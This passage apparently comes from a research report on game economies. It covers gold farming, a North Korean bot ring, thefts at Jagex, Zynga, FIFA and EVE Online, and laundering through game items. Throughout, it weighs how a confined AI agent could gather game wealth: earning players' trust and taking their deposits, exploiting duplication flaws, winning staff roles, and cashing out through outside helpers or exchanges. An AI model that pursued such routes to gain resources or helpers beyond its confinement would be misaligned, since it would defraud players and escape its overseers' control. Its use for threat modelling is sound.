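| Middlemen's cut | 62 percent | 30 percent | $27 to $50 |

The hours range from a part-timer's 20 a week to Verdict's 16 a day. The prices come from The Economist in November 2019 and Polygon in May 2020, and the range for bans is a guess. For one person in one month, hours matter most, followed by gold per hour. A human farmer soon runs out of hours, but someone with bots can add hours by running more accounts, as long as each account earns more than it costs to run and replace.

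As farmers put in more hours, they eventually earn less for each one. An official at Jagex told Kotaku Australia that gold farmers visibly changed the price of whatever they concentrated on. He gave the example of the item Wine of Zamorak, which fell from nearly 3,000 gold to 1,500 during 2017. A farmer who gathered only the wine would have needed almost twice as many bottles to earn the same gold.

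Over several years, the street price of game money can affect a farm's income more than anything else. Heeks gives the accounts of a World of Warcraft farm in Beijing around 2005, whose ten workers produced a total of 60,000 gold a month. At $17 per 100 gold, that sold for $10,200, and the farm's costs were $2,790, so it would have broken even at about $4.70 per 100. By the middle of 2008, players were paying about $2 per 100, and the same output would have sold for $1,200. Heeks calculated that game money lost about three quarters of its dollar value across the leading games between 2005 and 2008. Since the trade survived, the remaining farms must have been gathering more gold per hour or spending less to do it.

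### The 2011 South Korean case

The case closest to an AI agent's situation involved programs playing for people who had little access to the outside economy themselves. In August 2011, police in Seoul announced that they had broken up a ring that hired about 30 North Korean programmers, housed them in northeastern China and made money from South Korean online games, including Lineage and Dungeon Fighter. The ring had made 6.4 billion won, about $6 million, since June 2009, according to Governance Now's *Police bust online gang using North Korean hackers* (2011). Police had arrested five people and were investigating others. These details come from the police and unnamed investigators, and none of the press accounts cites a court's findings.

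The programmers, graduates of leading universities in Pyongyang, wrote software that played the games automatically. They received 55 percent of the money, according to a New York Times report that North Korean Economy Watch quotes. That would be about 3.5 billion won, which is consistent with Governance Now's figure of "more than three billion won" plus food and lodging. Spread over 30 people and 26 months, it comes to roughly $4,200 a month each, nearly thirty times what Heeks found a Chinese gold farm worker earned.

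The police said that the programmers sent some of their share to agents in Pyongyang. The programmers came from the state-run Korea Computer Center and from a trading company that, according to the police, answers to Office 39, the Communist Party agency that collects foreign currency for the leadership. GameSpot reported in *North Korea employing game hackers* that more than half of the $6 million went to Pyongyang, but it seems to have confused the programmers' share with the part they passed on. In *Online gaming funds North Korean nukes*, Maclean's connected the money to the nuclear programme because Office 39 allegedly helps to fund it, but nobody traced any of the ring's money to the programme.

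Accounts also differ on how the ring earned its money. GameSpot reports that it ran bots around the clock and used trading sites to sell what they gathered. Maclean's similarly describes unmanned computers collecting points, which the hackers sold to players. But Caoili (2011), in *This Week In Korean Online Gaming News*, reports that the programmers sold about 12,000 copies of their software to people who wanted a program to play for them. The Associated Press, quoted by North Korean Economy Watch, also says the ring shared profits from selling programs.

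Software sales were probably a large part of the business. Governance Now reports that the charges were for creating illegal programs and distributing them to clients, which would be strange if the ring had mainly been farming. If all $6 million had come from those 12,000 copies, each would have brought in about $500, which is a lot for a game bot but possible for one that earns its owner money. The ring could easily have earned money from both software sales and farming, and no published figure separates the two. The $6 million is therefore an upper limit on what the ring's own farming brought in, and it excludes whatever customers earned with the software.

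North Korea's response is unclear too. GameSpot reports that the North denied involvement and accused Seoul of inventing a conspiracy. In the Associated Press story, North Korea denies earlier accusations that it attacked a South Korean bank and various websites.

A confined agent could have replaced the bots in this operation. Players can gather goods in Lineage and hand them to a buyer's character, so an agent that played well enough could do both without the ring's software. It could not have written and sold programs or broken into the game companies' servers, as the police said the programmers did. Getting paid on a trading site, cashing out, paying for the programmers' lodgings and sending money to Pyongyang all required people with accounts and contacts outside the games.

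An investigator told the Associated Press that the ring had approached the programmers because they were skilled and could help it get around the limits of national jurisdictions. An agent known to produce a lot of gold might attract outside helpers in the same way, since they could make money from it whatever its goals were. But the helpers would hold the money. The agent's only leverage would be to stop delivering gold, and it could not check how they had spent their share or its own.

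## What do thefts and account sales show?

Stealing game wealth is much quicker than farming it. In 2018 a Jagex employee took about 705 billion gold pieces from players of Old School RuneScape in less than five months. In *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026), the Court of Appeal estimated that a player might need 15 hours to earn the gold that one bond fetches, now about 13 million pieces. At that rate, earning 705 billion would take more than 800,000 hours, or about 400 years of full-time work.

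All of the gold came from 68 accounts, which held an average of more than 10 billion pieces each, worth about £8,000 at Jagex's valuation.

### Why people buy and steal accounts

Whoever has an account's username and password controls everything its characters own. A player could sell some of that separately, such as gold or armour. But a player can't transfer a character's skill levels, which can take hundreds of hours to build up, so anyone who wants them without the work has to buy a whole account or pay somebody to train their character.

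A character's reputation and access also stay with it when someone else takes over the account. The largest player-run bank in EVE Online took most of its deposits through one character. Anyone who logged in as that character could have received customers' money, and the customers would have believed they were dealing with a man they had known for years.

Under Jagex's 2018 terms, accounts belonged to the company forever, and it did not recognise their transfer from one person to another. Jagex also warned that players could lose real money they had paid in "prohibited transactions, such as account trading" if it closed the account, so it evidently knew that people bought accounts anyway.

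Buyers and sellers of gold usually find each other on trading websites or chat services such as Discord, as the Court of Appeal described. Either the payment or the gold has to go first, and if the other party then disappears, the victim can hardly complain to an operator that bans both sides of the trade. Marketplaces deal with this by holding the money in escrow:

1. The buyer pays the marketplace, which keeps the money for the time being.
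2. The seller delivers the gold, item or account.
3. The buyer confirms that it arrived.
4. The marketplace pays the seller, minus a fee, or decides who is right if the two disagree.

Seller ratings help because a cheat loses future customers. A seller who expects to make £2 on each of a thousand future sales has £2,000 to lose, so cheating somebody out of £100 would be foolish, but cheating somebody out of £5,000 might be worth it.

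Accounts are riskier to buy than items. A seller who has handed over a sword no longer controls it, but the first owner of an account may still know enough about it to persuade the operator's support staff that it is his and get it back. The buyer has to trust him long after the marketplace has paid him. The websites that hire players to boost other people's characters have a similar problem, which is probably why one of them took a $250 deposit from the Venezuelan player who had sold it his account.

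A confined agent could not list items or collect ratings on a marketplace. It could sell its own account only if somebody had told it the password and it could pass the password on through the game's chat. Whoever set up the account could sell it, along with everything the agent had earned and any reputation it had built, without the agent's agreement.

### The theft at Jagex

Jagex hired Andrew Lakeman, known to players as Mod Jed, as a content developer in 2015. His job gave him no authority to open players' accounts. A separate team did that, mostly to help people who had lost their passwords. According to the prosecution, Lakeman hacked his way in or used that team's credentials, emptied the accounts and transferred the gold to buyers, who paid him in Bitcoin and ordinary money.

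Jagex's support staff first thought the missing items were a temporary glitch (Kotzer, 2026, *Former Old School RuneScape Developer Sentenced For Stealing In-Game Gold From Players*). When the losses resumed, the company noticed that somebody was recovering accounts with information that even their real owners were unlikely to know, which pointed to an employee. It set a trap on its own network and caught Lakeman, whom police arrested in July 2019. He denied the thefts at first, but police found messages in which he told his wife he planned to "make a lot of money" before he left Jagex (GamesRadar+, *Court sentences disgraced Old School RuneScape dev who stole players' gold*).

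Jagex put the trading value of the 705 billion stolen gold pieces at £543,123, or about £0.77 per million. That was roughly a dollar at the time, about twice what illicit sellers charged at the end of 2021. The Court of Appeal noted that in 2018 a buyer on the black market paid about £2.70 for as much gold as a £6 bond would bring. At £0.77 per million, £2.70 buys 3.5 million pieces, so a bond must have sold for about that much gold then, compared with 13 million now. Getting 705 billion pieces legally, by buying bonds and selling them in the game, would have cost about £1.2 million.

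Lakeman probably received less than £543,123, which the UK Supreme Court's *R v Lakeman* (2026) describes as the estimated total of the sales. The police found that he had banked a little more than £364,829 from cryptocurrency dealers. If this was everything he made, he got about 52 pence per million. No published account explains the difference, but he may have sold to resellers at a discount, kept some of the Bitcoin or lost money when its price fell.

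### How the court decided that gold can be stolen

Lakeman faced five charges: one of breaking into the accounts with intent to steal, one of theft, and three of money laundering, for exchanging the gold for Bitcoin, possessing the Bitcoin, and exchanging it for ordinary money. All five depended on whether a person can steal gold pieces. English law defines theft as dishonestly taking "property belonging to another," and Lakeman's lawyers argued that gold pieces were not property.

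Jagex's own terms seemed to support them. Under these, game money has no inherent value and is not a player's "own private property," and Jagex can delete it whenever it likes. Players hold only a licence to use the game, and the amount of money in an account supposedly measures the extent of that licence. (The appeal judges found this last idea hard to make sense of, since having more gold doesn't entitle anyone to more of the game.)

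In April 2025 Judge Grey ruled for the defence at Cambridge Crown Court, without relying on the terms. His main reason was that gold pieces were not sufficiently rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of them did not prevent someone else's. The game could supply infinite gold, and new players could become rich without taking anything from existing ones. He thought this made gold closer to pure information, which English courts do not treat as property. In the leading case on this point, from 1979, the court held that a student who borrowed an exam paper, read it and returned it had not stolen the questions.

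The prosecution appealed, and in January 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling. It pointed out that a manufacturer can make identical paper clips without limit, yet each clip is still somebody's property. Gold pieces count as property because other people can't use the particular ones that a player holds, and she no longer has them once she spends them or gives them away. An exam question is different, because someone can learn it without making anybody else forget it.

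The court also distinguished the gold from the computer code that represents it. Someone could copy the code onto another machine without getting any gold, because only the record on Jagex's servers counts in the game. When one player pays another, the software deletes one record and creates a new one, but the judges thought this made no difference, since the first player has lost the gold and the second has gained it.

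The terms gave Lakeman no defence because, in the court's view, the law of theft does not depend on whether the victim could sue to get the property back. One drug dealer can steal another's drugs, even though no court would order their return. A driver who hires a car and sells it is guilty of theft, even though the hire contract forbids the sale. The judges applied two tests from an earlier case about export quotas in Hong Kong: whether people freely buy and sell the thing, and whether dishonest dealing could deprive its owner of its benefit. Gold passed both tests, and Jagex's ban on selling it outside the game did not matter because people sold it regularly.

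A Dutch case also influenced the judges. Two attackers had used violence and threats to make a 13-year-old boy hand over a RuneScape amulet and mask, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld a theft conviction in 2012. If Lakeman's lawyers were right, an English court could not have convicted the attackers of robbery, which the Court of Appeal thought would be "surprising and unsatisfactory." In the Dutch case, the influence went the other way, from the physical world into the game.

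This seems like the right result for the law of theft, but it is narrow. The court rejected the prosecution's argument that players had a contractual right to their gold, and did not decide whether they own it under civil law. TechnoLlama (2026), a legal blog, suggests that the defence might have won if civil property rights had been the test. The court also said that judges should examine other kinds of game assets case by case.

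The ruling did fill a gap in the law. A few years before Lakeman's thefts, a 21-year-old named Burrell broke into RuneScape accounts and sold what he took for up to £3,000. Softpedia's *21 Year Old Admits Hacking RuneScape Accounts to Steal Virtual Goods* reports that prosecutors could not charge him with theft because the goods were virtual, so they charged him with unauthorised access to a computer. He received a community order and 150 hours of unpaid work.

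On 8 June 2026, three UK Supreme Court justices refused Lakeman permission to appeal because his application did not raise "an arguable point of law" (UK Supreme Court, *Permission to Appeal*, 2026). He then pleaded guilty, so no jury heard the evidence. On 3 September, the Crown Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for two years, so he will serve the time only if he reoffends or breaks the court's conditions. He must also do 150 hours of unpaid work, the same as Burrell.

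### Coins for matches that nobody played

Four Americans made far more money than Lakeman without taking anything from another player. In the football game FIFA, players earn coins mainly by playing matches. The group wrote software that reported thousands of matches within seconds to the servers of the game's publisher, Electronic Arts (EA), which then credited the group with coins. The group sold the coins for more than $16 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fourth Defendant Convicted in Scheme that Defrauded Software Company* (2016).

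Three of the men pleaded guilty. In November 2016, a jury convicted the fourth, Anthony Clark, of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Prosecutors treated EA as the victim, but the $16 million did not come from EA. The FBI alleged that it came from black-market dealers in Europe and China, Kotaku Australia reported when the trial began. Those dealers presumably resold the coins to players.

The group could make coins at almost no cost, whereas a farmer has to play for them and a thief has to find somebody who has them, but it still needed enough buyers. A case at Zynga, an American company that runs an online poker game, suggests how hard it can be to sell a large amount of game money. Ashley Mitchell, a British man, broke into the company's system, stole two employees' identities and took 400 billion poker chips, which news reports valued at £7 million. He sold about a third of them before he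 was caught and made £53,612, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Zynga poker hacker jailed for two years*. That is about 2 percent of the reported value of the chips he sold.

### The bank in EVE Online

An Australian player named Richard, known in EVE Online as Ricdic, came closer than any other thief to using only the game. He helped run EBank, the game's largest player-run bank. In 2009 he took about 200 billion ISK of its deposits and sold ISK for 6,300 Australian dollars, or about $5,100, according to The Escapist. He put the money towards a house deposit and his son's medical expenses.

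EVE lets players form corporations, which can hold shared money and goods, and some players have used them to run banks or sell shares. Such a bank takes deposits of ISK, pays interest and lends the money out. Only the reputation of the people in charge backs its promises. According to a New York Times story quoted in Opinio Juris' *Financial Scams and Lessons from the Metaverse* (2009), EVE had no financial regulator, deposit insurance or lender of last resort.

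The Laboratorium's *When Virtual Banks Fail* (2006) had given depositors a warning by discussing the collapse of an earlier venture, the EVE Intergalactic Bank, which had offered interest of a few percent. EBank responded to fears of another collapse with a board of directors, an auditor and large reserves. The Escapist reported that when customers of another player-run bank, Dynasty Banking, rushed to withdraw their money, Ricdic said publicly that Dynasty probably wouldn't need help but that EBank would provide backup.

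All this made EBank look safe, but it did not stop Ricdic from taking money. He headed the corporation that held the bank's collateral, and most customers sent their deposits to his character. In Engadget's *New perspective on EVE Online's latest bank embezzlement* (2009), an insider who had known him for more than two years said Ricdic could have taken the collateral too, or waited for more deposits. The insider considered the theft a "knee-jerk reaction."

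Ricdic's own account is consistent with this. He said he got the idea from a spam email advertising a website that bought game money, and decided on the spot to "skim off the top," according to The Independent's *Gamer steals from virtual world to pay real debts*. So he appears to have already had people's trust when he needed money, rather than to have spent years winning it in order to rob them.

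The bank at first told customers only that it had "technical problems" and asked them not to make deposits, according to Engadget's *EVE Online's largest player-run bank rocked by embezzlement* (2009). When the theft became public, they withdrew about 600 billion ISK, three times what Ricdic had taken. EBank said in a statement published by Boing Boing (2009) that supporters had deposited 105 billion to help it and that it was "extremely sound." By August, however, it had frozen its customers' accounts because it had far less money than many people had thought, according to bobmorning's Slashdot post *Virtual Bank Woes*.

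EVE's operator, then called CCP, banned Ricdic for selling the ISK. It would have let him keep playing if he had only stolen it. The theft hurt depositors, but CCP had designed a game in which players can rob and deceive each other, and deciding whom to trust is part of the challenge. A fraud moves ISK from one player to another without creating any, and the victims knew, or could have known, that the rules would not protect them.

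Selling ISK affects players who never agreed to that risk, because it lets buyers use money from outside the game to gain an advantage over them. "It unbalances the game," CCP's Ned Coker said. CCP also had a commercial reason to object, since it had begun selling PLEX the year before and black-market sellers competed with it. In 2006, The Laboratorium described EVE as completely permissive about selling items for real money, which was either a mistake or no longer true by 2009.

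*Lakeman* does not make every fraud in EVE a crime in England. The Court of Appeal considered only RuneScape gold, and theft also requires dishonesty. A player who took ISK in a way the rules allowed could argue that he was playing the game as everyone understood it. That argument would be weaker if he had planned from the start to sell the ISK for cash.

### Access, flaws and trust

The thieves relied on different things, and a confined agent would have only some of them.

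| Case | What the thief relied on | Money received | Could a confined agent do the same in the game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeman, RuneScape | Access to the operator's account recovery system | At least £364,829 | No |
| Mitchell, Zynga poker | Two employees' stolen identities | £53,612 | No |
| Clark and others, FIFA | A flaw in how the servers credited matches | Over $16 million | No, but it might find a flaw it could use through ordinary play |
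| Ricdic, EVE Online | Other players' trust | About $5,100 | Yes |

A confined agent has no access to the operator's systems. It might trick a player into revealing a password in the game's chat, but it could not use the password, because logging in is not an action inside the game. This would change if somebody gave the agent a staff role, such as moderator or support assistant. Wiggin's *From loot to litigation* (2026), a law firm's commentary on Lakeman's case, advises game companies to review which employees can get into players' accounts, and the same advice would apply to software.

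The agent also could not copy the FIFA scheme, which used separate software to send false results to EA's servers. But some flaws let players create money or duplicate items through actions the game allows, and an agent that tried enough combinations might find one. How much it could make would then depend on how soon the operator noticed.

Trust is the only thing on the list that an agent could acquire just by playing. It could repay loans on time for months, accept a position in a player-run bank and receive deposits. Taking the deposits would be an ordinary transfer within the game, and EVE's rules would allow it. Ricdic made little money, but he took only part of what he could have. If 200 billion ISK was about a tenth of EBank's deposits, as the New York Times thought possible, the full deposits would have been worth about $51,000 at the price he got. The insider told Engadget that CCP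 banned him before he could sell everything he had taken, so the true price per ISK was probably higher.

An agent in Ricdic's position would have needed an outside helper to collect the 6,300 Australian dollars and spend them on the house. The helper would run some legal risk, at least if the agent had obtained the game money by breaking into accounts. Since *Lakeman*, an English court can treat game gold taken this way as stolen, and a person who knowingly sells stolen goods may be guilty of money laundering. The legal position is less clear if nobody told the agent to steal, because the law defines theft as the act of a dishonest person.

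## How has criminal money been moved through game items?

Money laundering disguises where criminal money came from so that the criminal can spend it safely. It classically has three stages. In placement, the launderer gets the money into the financial system, for example by mixing drug cash with the takings of a car wash. In layering, he moves it through several accounts or assets to make it hard to trace. In integration, he gets it back in a form he can explain, such as profits from the car wash.

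Criminals could use game items at every stage of money laundering. They could buy items with criminal money, pass them between characters and sell them to players, whose payments would look like a keen gamer's earnings. Analysts have warned about this since at least 2013, but there are few documented cases, and press reports have exaggerated several of them.

### Why game goods could suit a launderer

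Crijns pointed out in *Online games and money laundering* (2016), an article for the Dutch Anti Money Laundering Centre, that an online game isn't tied to any country. A player in Rotterdam can send in-game gold to a player in Bogotá within seconds, without using a bank.

Payments for game goods are also small. Jean-Loup Richet, a French security researcher, told PC Gamer that a series of five-dollar purchases doesn't set off alarms the way a $100,000 wire transfer would (*How microtransactions and in-game currencies can be used to launder money*). One person can open many accounts, and few games check their identity. Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, but game companies have "no universal AML [anti-money-laundering] obligations," according to *Gaming the system* (Rousselle and Lamphere-Englund, 2026), an article published by a United Nations crime research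 institute.

Some game companies do have such duties. In America, it depends partly on whether a game's currency can substitute for ordinary money (Gershel, 2019, *Popular Video Game Serves as a Reminder of Regulatory Risks*). Coins that only buy outfits for a character probably don't count, but coins that the developer will exchange for dollars probably do. Linden Lab had registered Second Life's currency business with the American authorities by 2017.

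Laundering money through a game is expensive, however. Every exchange takes a commission, so extra steps hide the trail better but leave less money at the end. At 10 percent per step, $1,000 becomes $729 after three steps. The game's operator also records each transfer and can confiscate the goods. For a 2013 study, Richet searched hackers' forums and found people who said they had laundered money in games, but he couldn't tell how common it was. He thought there was almost no chance that anybody was trying to launder a million dollars through World of Warcraft.

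### The Counter-Strike keys

Players of Counter-Strike: Global Offensive collected locked containers, each holding a random item such as a skin. To open one, a player needed a key, which Valve sold for real money. Until October 2019, players could trade keys with each other or resell them on Steam's market.

Traders came to use keys as a currency. The blog Moneyness (2019) explained that Valve sold keys at a fixed price, while the prices of skins went up and down. Forneloza's *CSGO key update likely to shake up the entire Steam economy* (2019) describes keys as "the most liquid asset" on Steam, meaning the easiest to sell quickly. Traders in Team Fortress 2, an older Valve game, had already used its keys and a few rare hats as currency.

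A fraudster could get money out of Steam by giving keys to someone who paid for them outside it, as other players did with skins.

On 28 October 2019, Valve barred players from trading or reselling newly bought CS:GO keys, which could "no longer leave the purchasing account," as bit-tech's *Valve blocks CS:GO key resale* reported. Buyers could still open containers with them, and keys bought before that date stayed tradable. Valve's announcement, which Forbes-Calvin quotes in *CS:GO loot box keys can no longer be resold*, said that most key trades had once been between legitimate customers, but that "worldwide fraud networks" had recently started using keys to cash in their gains. Valve now believed that "nearly all key purchases that end up being traded or sold" on its market came from fraud.

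Game Developer explained that the fraud took place outside Counter-Strike and that the criminals used keys to move the proceeds. Valve did not say what kind of fraud it was.

### What "nearly all" referred to

Valve's statement covered only keys that buyers later traded or sold. It did not cover keys that players used themselves or other in-game purchases. Suppose players bought 1,000 keys, used 900 to open containers and traded the other 100. If 95 of the traded keys came from fraud, they would make up nearly all the traded keys but less than a tenth of all the keys bought.

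Several publications misreported Valve's announcement. The headline of Vice's *‘Nearly All’ Counter-Strike Microtransactions Are Being Used for Money Laundering* applied the claim to every small purchase in the game, although the article quoted Valve correctly. BroBible's *Valve Discovered ‘Nearly All’ Global Microtransactions In ‘Counter-Strike* repeated the mistake in its headline. FairPlanet's *Criminals are using virtual money in video games to launder dirty money* then credited the finding to "a Vice investigation," when Vice had only reported on Valve's announcement. Four years later, ACAMS Today's *The Potential Perils of Online Gaming* (2023), written for people who work to prevent financial crime, reported Valve as saying that almost all "significant purchases" traded on the market were fraudulent, apparently because someone had read "key," the game item, as an adjective.

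The share of purchases that were fraudulent is unknown. Valve said nothing would change for "the vast majority" of users, who bought keys to open containers. That doesn't establish how many keys were bought fraudulently, because one fraudster might have bought thousands.

Valve published no data even for the narrower claim, and Engadget's *Fraud forces Valve to kill 'CS:GO' loot box key trading* pointed out that it had offered no proof. But Valve was well placed to know, since it sold the keys and presumably heard when cardholders disputed the charges. It also gave up its commission on resales, which it would be unlikely to do over a minor problem. It is therefore reasonable to believe that fraud had become a large part of the trade in keys, but there is not enough evidence to estimate its share or its value in money.

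### Where the trade went after the lock

Players could still move money out of Steam by buying skins there and selling them on outside websites, as Moneyness noted at the time. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve block Counter-Strike loot key reselling to fight money laundering*, traders expected to switch to Team Fortress 2 keys or to Arcanas, a type of expensive cosmetic item in Valve's Dota 2. Players could also keep trading the old Counter-Strike keys, though the number of keys could only fall as people used them.

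These were predictions by ordinary traders, and no published record shows what the fraud networks did next. The best data come from *Money laundering through video games, a criminals’ playground*, in which Cooke and Marshall examined five days of trading on Steam's market in August 2020, ten months after the lock, to see whether methods for spotting suspicious bank transactions would work on game items.

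Blazewicz reports in *Money Laundering on Steam* that the busiest seller made more than 6,000 sales in the five days, or about one every 72 seconds around the clock. Software was almost certainly doing the trading. Some accounts were among both the ten busiest buyers and the ten busiest sellers, and some repeatedly sold items to the same buyer at the same price. Cooke and Marshall concluded that these users might be manipulating the market or doing something else, not necessarily laundering money. They had counted trades but not looked at the items' value. An ordinary dealer who buys cheaply and resells all day could produce much the same pattern.

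One item accounted for 14.1 percent of the trades. Blazewicz assumes it was a key, but Cooke and Marshall did not identify it, and only keys from before the lock could still be traded.

The lock therefore closed one route, but there is no evidence that it reduced the fraud overall. Valve acknowledged that the lock also took a convenient currency away from honest traders.

### Game goods bought with stolen cards

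In the best-documented schemes, criminals buy game goods with stolen card details and sell them at a discount. A thief who buys $100 of game money with a stolen card and sells it for $60 makes $60 in profit. The customer saves $40, and the cardholder, the bank or the game company bears the loss.

*Gaming the System*, an October 2019 briefing from the British security think tank RUSI, argues that buying game goods with a stolen card is essentially no different from buying anything else online with one. The thief uses the goods to get money quickly from a card number that may stop working at any moment. He has no dirty cash to clean, though most press reports still call this laundering.

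In June 2018, the security firm Kromtech found an unprotected database containing 37,606 card numbers. According to Vice's *Scammers Are Using ‘Clash of Clans’ to Launder Money*, the database belonged to a group that had automated almost the whole process. Software opened accounts with Apple, tried one card after another, bought resources in mobile games such as Clash of Clans and advertised them for sale. Game accounts loaded with these resources sold for $30 to $90 each. Kromtech verified that the group had used just under 20,000 of the cards, and estimated that the scheme had run for about a month and a half.

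This evidence is fairly strong. Kromtech had the group's own database, Vice confirmed some details by viewing the Facebook group where the scammers organised, and Kromtech wrote a report for the U.S. Department of Justice. But Kromtech did not know how much the thieves had made. Kotaku's *Criminals are using Clash of Clans to launder money* put the total at hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is possible, since one $30 sale per card would come to about $600,000, but the number of sales is unknown.

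The evidence is weaker for Fortnite, a shooting game whose currency is called V-bucks. In January 2019, Cuthbertson reported in *How children playing Fortnite are helping to fuel organised crime* that criminals were buying V-bucks with stolen cards and selling them at a discount on social media and the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software. Employees of the security firm Sixgill had posed as customers and found sellers working in Chinese, Russian, Spanish, Arabic and English. This shows that people were offering discounted V-bucks, but not how many sales they made, and Cuthbertson said the criminals' profit was unclear.

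The article reported that Fortnite items had sold for more than $250,000 on eBay in 60 days, a total that would include any legitimate sales. The summary of *Toezicht op virtuele valuta*, a Dutch law article, misreported these sales as about £250,000 laundered every 60 days through a single game, also changing dollars to pounds. At the Dutch centre, Crijns (2019), in *Money laundering with Fortnite*, took the reports as evidence that his earlier article had been "more than just a theoretical exercise." He was right about stolen cards, but much of that article was about more elaborate schemes, such as a criminal group running its own game.

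Some police cases have been much smaller. In the South Korean city of Gunsan, police arrested a phone shop employee on suspicion of using customers' personal details to buy game money, some of which she sold for cash. *Agency Employee Who Stole Customer Information to Make 30 Million Won Payment* (Min) reports eight confirmed victims. The sum in the title is a little over $20,000.

ACAMS Today describes a larger scheme on Twitch, a site for broadcasting gameplay. Criminals used stolen cards to buy Bits, the site's currency for tips, and gave them to broadcasters, who returned most of the value. The scheme reportedly involved nearly $10 million and led to 40 arrests. It didn't use a game economy, but the broadcasters acted as outside helpers by receiving the money and passing it on. The same article mentions a court filing that accused more than 300 Roblox users of laundering, but says most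 of them seem to have been children cheating each other out of items.

### Two South Korean cases

In October 2008, Seoul police announced that they had broken up a ring that sent $38 million from South Korea to China in 18 months. Engadget's *Gold farmers connected with $38 million money laundering bust* (2008) relied on the Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo and said some details were unclear. The ring's leader, a man named Jeong, had allegedly sold game money that others produced in China with cheap labour and malicious software. Police also charged 11 Koreans whose bank accounts the ring had used.

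The $38 million came from game money, but the ring seems to have laundered it through bank transfers, not through game currency as people often say. Koster (2008), in *Laundering money in MMOs*, relays a report that the ring wired the money to a company in Hong Kong that existed only on paper, as payment for purchases. According to Kotaku's *Launder That Money*, these false purchases led to the arrests.

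That makes the case more relevant to a confined agent, whose wealth would also come from a game. The ring moved about $2.1 million a month, as much as 200 farms like the one Heeks described in Beijing would have sold at 2005 prices, so it was probably moving money for many producers. Its reported commission of 3 to 5 percent, or $1.1 million to $1.9 million in total, made it a cheap way for farmers without Korean bank accounts to get paid.

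A more recent prosecution did involve money from an outside crime. In November 2025, South Korean investigators announced the indictment of four people, including the head of a game-money exchange business. Kim reported in *Exchanging 51 Billion Won in Game Money* (2025) that they had allegedly sold 51 billion won (about $35 million) of game money through fraudulent bank accounts between November 2022 and April 2025. In the process, they received about 400 million won ($270,000) that others had stolen through phone scams.

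The scam victims' money was less than 1 percent of the 51 billion won reported in headlines. Most of the rest presumably came from customers who wanted game money. Their purchases hid the scam money well, since investigators had to trace nearly 500,000 transactions. Kim also reports that the defendants made 4.7 billion won from laundering. That can't have been their fee for handling 400 million won. At about 9 percent of total sales, it looks more like their income from the whole business. These are prosecutors' allegations, but they rest on bank records, which makes them better evidence than most published claims about laundering through games.

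### How much have investigators confirmed?

RUSI's briefing separates several activities that reports often lump together. Some criminals steal players' goods or buy goods with stolen cards, and RUSI found ample evidence of both. Others spend criminal money on games for fun. Kevin Lee Co, an American, admitted stealing $4.8 million from his employer and spent $1 million of it on the mobile game Game of War. Because that money stayed in the game, spending it there did not launder it.

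The two RUSI researchers also considered a drug trafficker who buys game money and gives it to an accomplice abroad, who sells it. This would involve all three stages of laundering, but they were "not aware of confirmed case studies" of it. They thought imposing money-laundering rules on games would go too far without more evidence, and suggested that companies whose goods sell for cash should check customers' identities voluntarily.

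Valve announced its lock on keys about two weeks later. The announcement did not clearly provide the missing case, because Valve never said whether the fraud networks were laundering money they already had or just using stolen cards. The South Korean indictment of 2025 comes closer, but the scam victims' money passed through the bank accounts of a game-money business, and Kim's report doesn't establish that anyone moved it between countries or players as game goods.

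Crijns had no laundering case to describe in 2016 either, and asked readers to send in experiences from their own investigations. Ten years later, Rousselle and Lamphere-Englund still mention no prosecution, yet they conclude that systemic exploitation of these platforms is inevitable without coordinated oversight. They describe the gaps in regulation convincingly, but those gaps aren't evidence of how many criminals use them. Few people may have been caught because few were looking, as Richet suggested, or because there are easier ways to launder money, which he also believed.

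### Why a launderer's sums do not apply to an agent

A launderer brings money into a game and takes most of it out again. A confined agent starts with nothing and has to earn whatever it sells, so the formula for a farmer's earnings applies to it. The formula for a launderer is different:

launderer's cash = money brought in × share left after discounts and fees

A launderer and a player who cashes out earnings both need buyers, and both lose some of the value when they sell. But the amount a launderer brings into the game depends on how much he or someone else has stolen, and is unrelated to how much a player can earn.

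A thief who buys $10,000 of game goods with stolen cards and sells them at 40 percent off makes $6,000, perhaps within days and without playing. To make the same amount by gathering Old School RuneScape gold, an agent would need about 12 billion pieces at the 49.5 cents per million that illicit sellers charged in 2021. At a million an hour, which the Venezuelan farmers could manage, that would take about 12,000 hours, or more than 16 months without a break. The $38 million from 2008 is the only large sum here that came mostly from producing game money, and it took a great many workers and programs.

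An agent selling game gold would also find buyers, who rarely ask where the goods came from. If it gathered the gold honestly, it would offer them the same product at less risk. But it would be competing with thieves who can sell at almost any price, which would hold down the price it could get.

Large numbers of small trades can also continue for months before anyone notices or intervenes. The South Korean exchange allegedly operated for two and a half years, and Kromtech discovered the card scheme only because the thieves had left their database open. Both cases were eventually caught, so we can't use them to estimate what share of such transfers escapes notice.

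An agent might even move criminal money for someone else. If it traded with anyone who made a good offer, a launderer could pass goods through it without the agent or its operators knowing where the goods came from. The agent would make a profit in game money, while the launderer kept control of everything outside the game.

An agent could cash out more easily through an exchange business, because it would not have to find a player who wanted its gold. It could deliver the gold to the exchange's character, and the exchange would sell it. The agent would still need a helper outside the game to receive the payment.

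## How do contacts made in a game lead people to act outside it?

People who play together often come to trust each other, and some then do things for each other outside the game without payment. Yee's *Befriending Ogres and Wood-Elves* tells stories of such help, taken from surveys of players of the fantasy game EverQuest between 1999 and 2001. In one, a 53-year-old man lost his character's body and everything it carried in a place he could not reach. He told a friend he knew only through the game. She dropped what she was doing to help, and got her son-in-law, who wasn't playing at the time, to log in and help too.

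### How shared play builds trust

In the surveys that Yee reports, 60 percent of men and 75 percent of women said some of their EverQuest friendships were at least as good as their offline ones. About 23 percent of men and 32 percent of women had told online friends personal matters or secrets they had never told offline friends. People who answer surveys about a game are probably among its keener players, so these figures may be too high for players in general. But later research has found similar results. According to the review *Health Benefits of Video Games in Adolescents and Young Adults*, up to 75 percent of online players say they have made "good friends" in their games, and between 40 and 70 percent discuss personal topics with them.

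Yee thinks the design of EverQuest explains much of this. A warrior in the game can't heal his own wounds and a cleric is weak in a fight, so they need each other. Players can also help each other with little effort, since a five-second spell can save another player an hour of dangerous travel. Players asked about their most memorable experience described favours like these and very rarely mentioned a trade. One cleric revived a stranger's character and refused payment. A month later, when monsters killed the cleric's own group, about 30 members of the stranger's guild (a standing club of players) came to the rescue.

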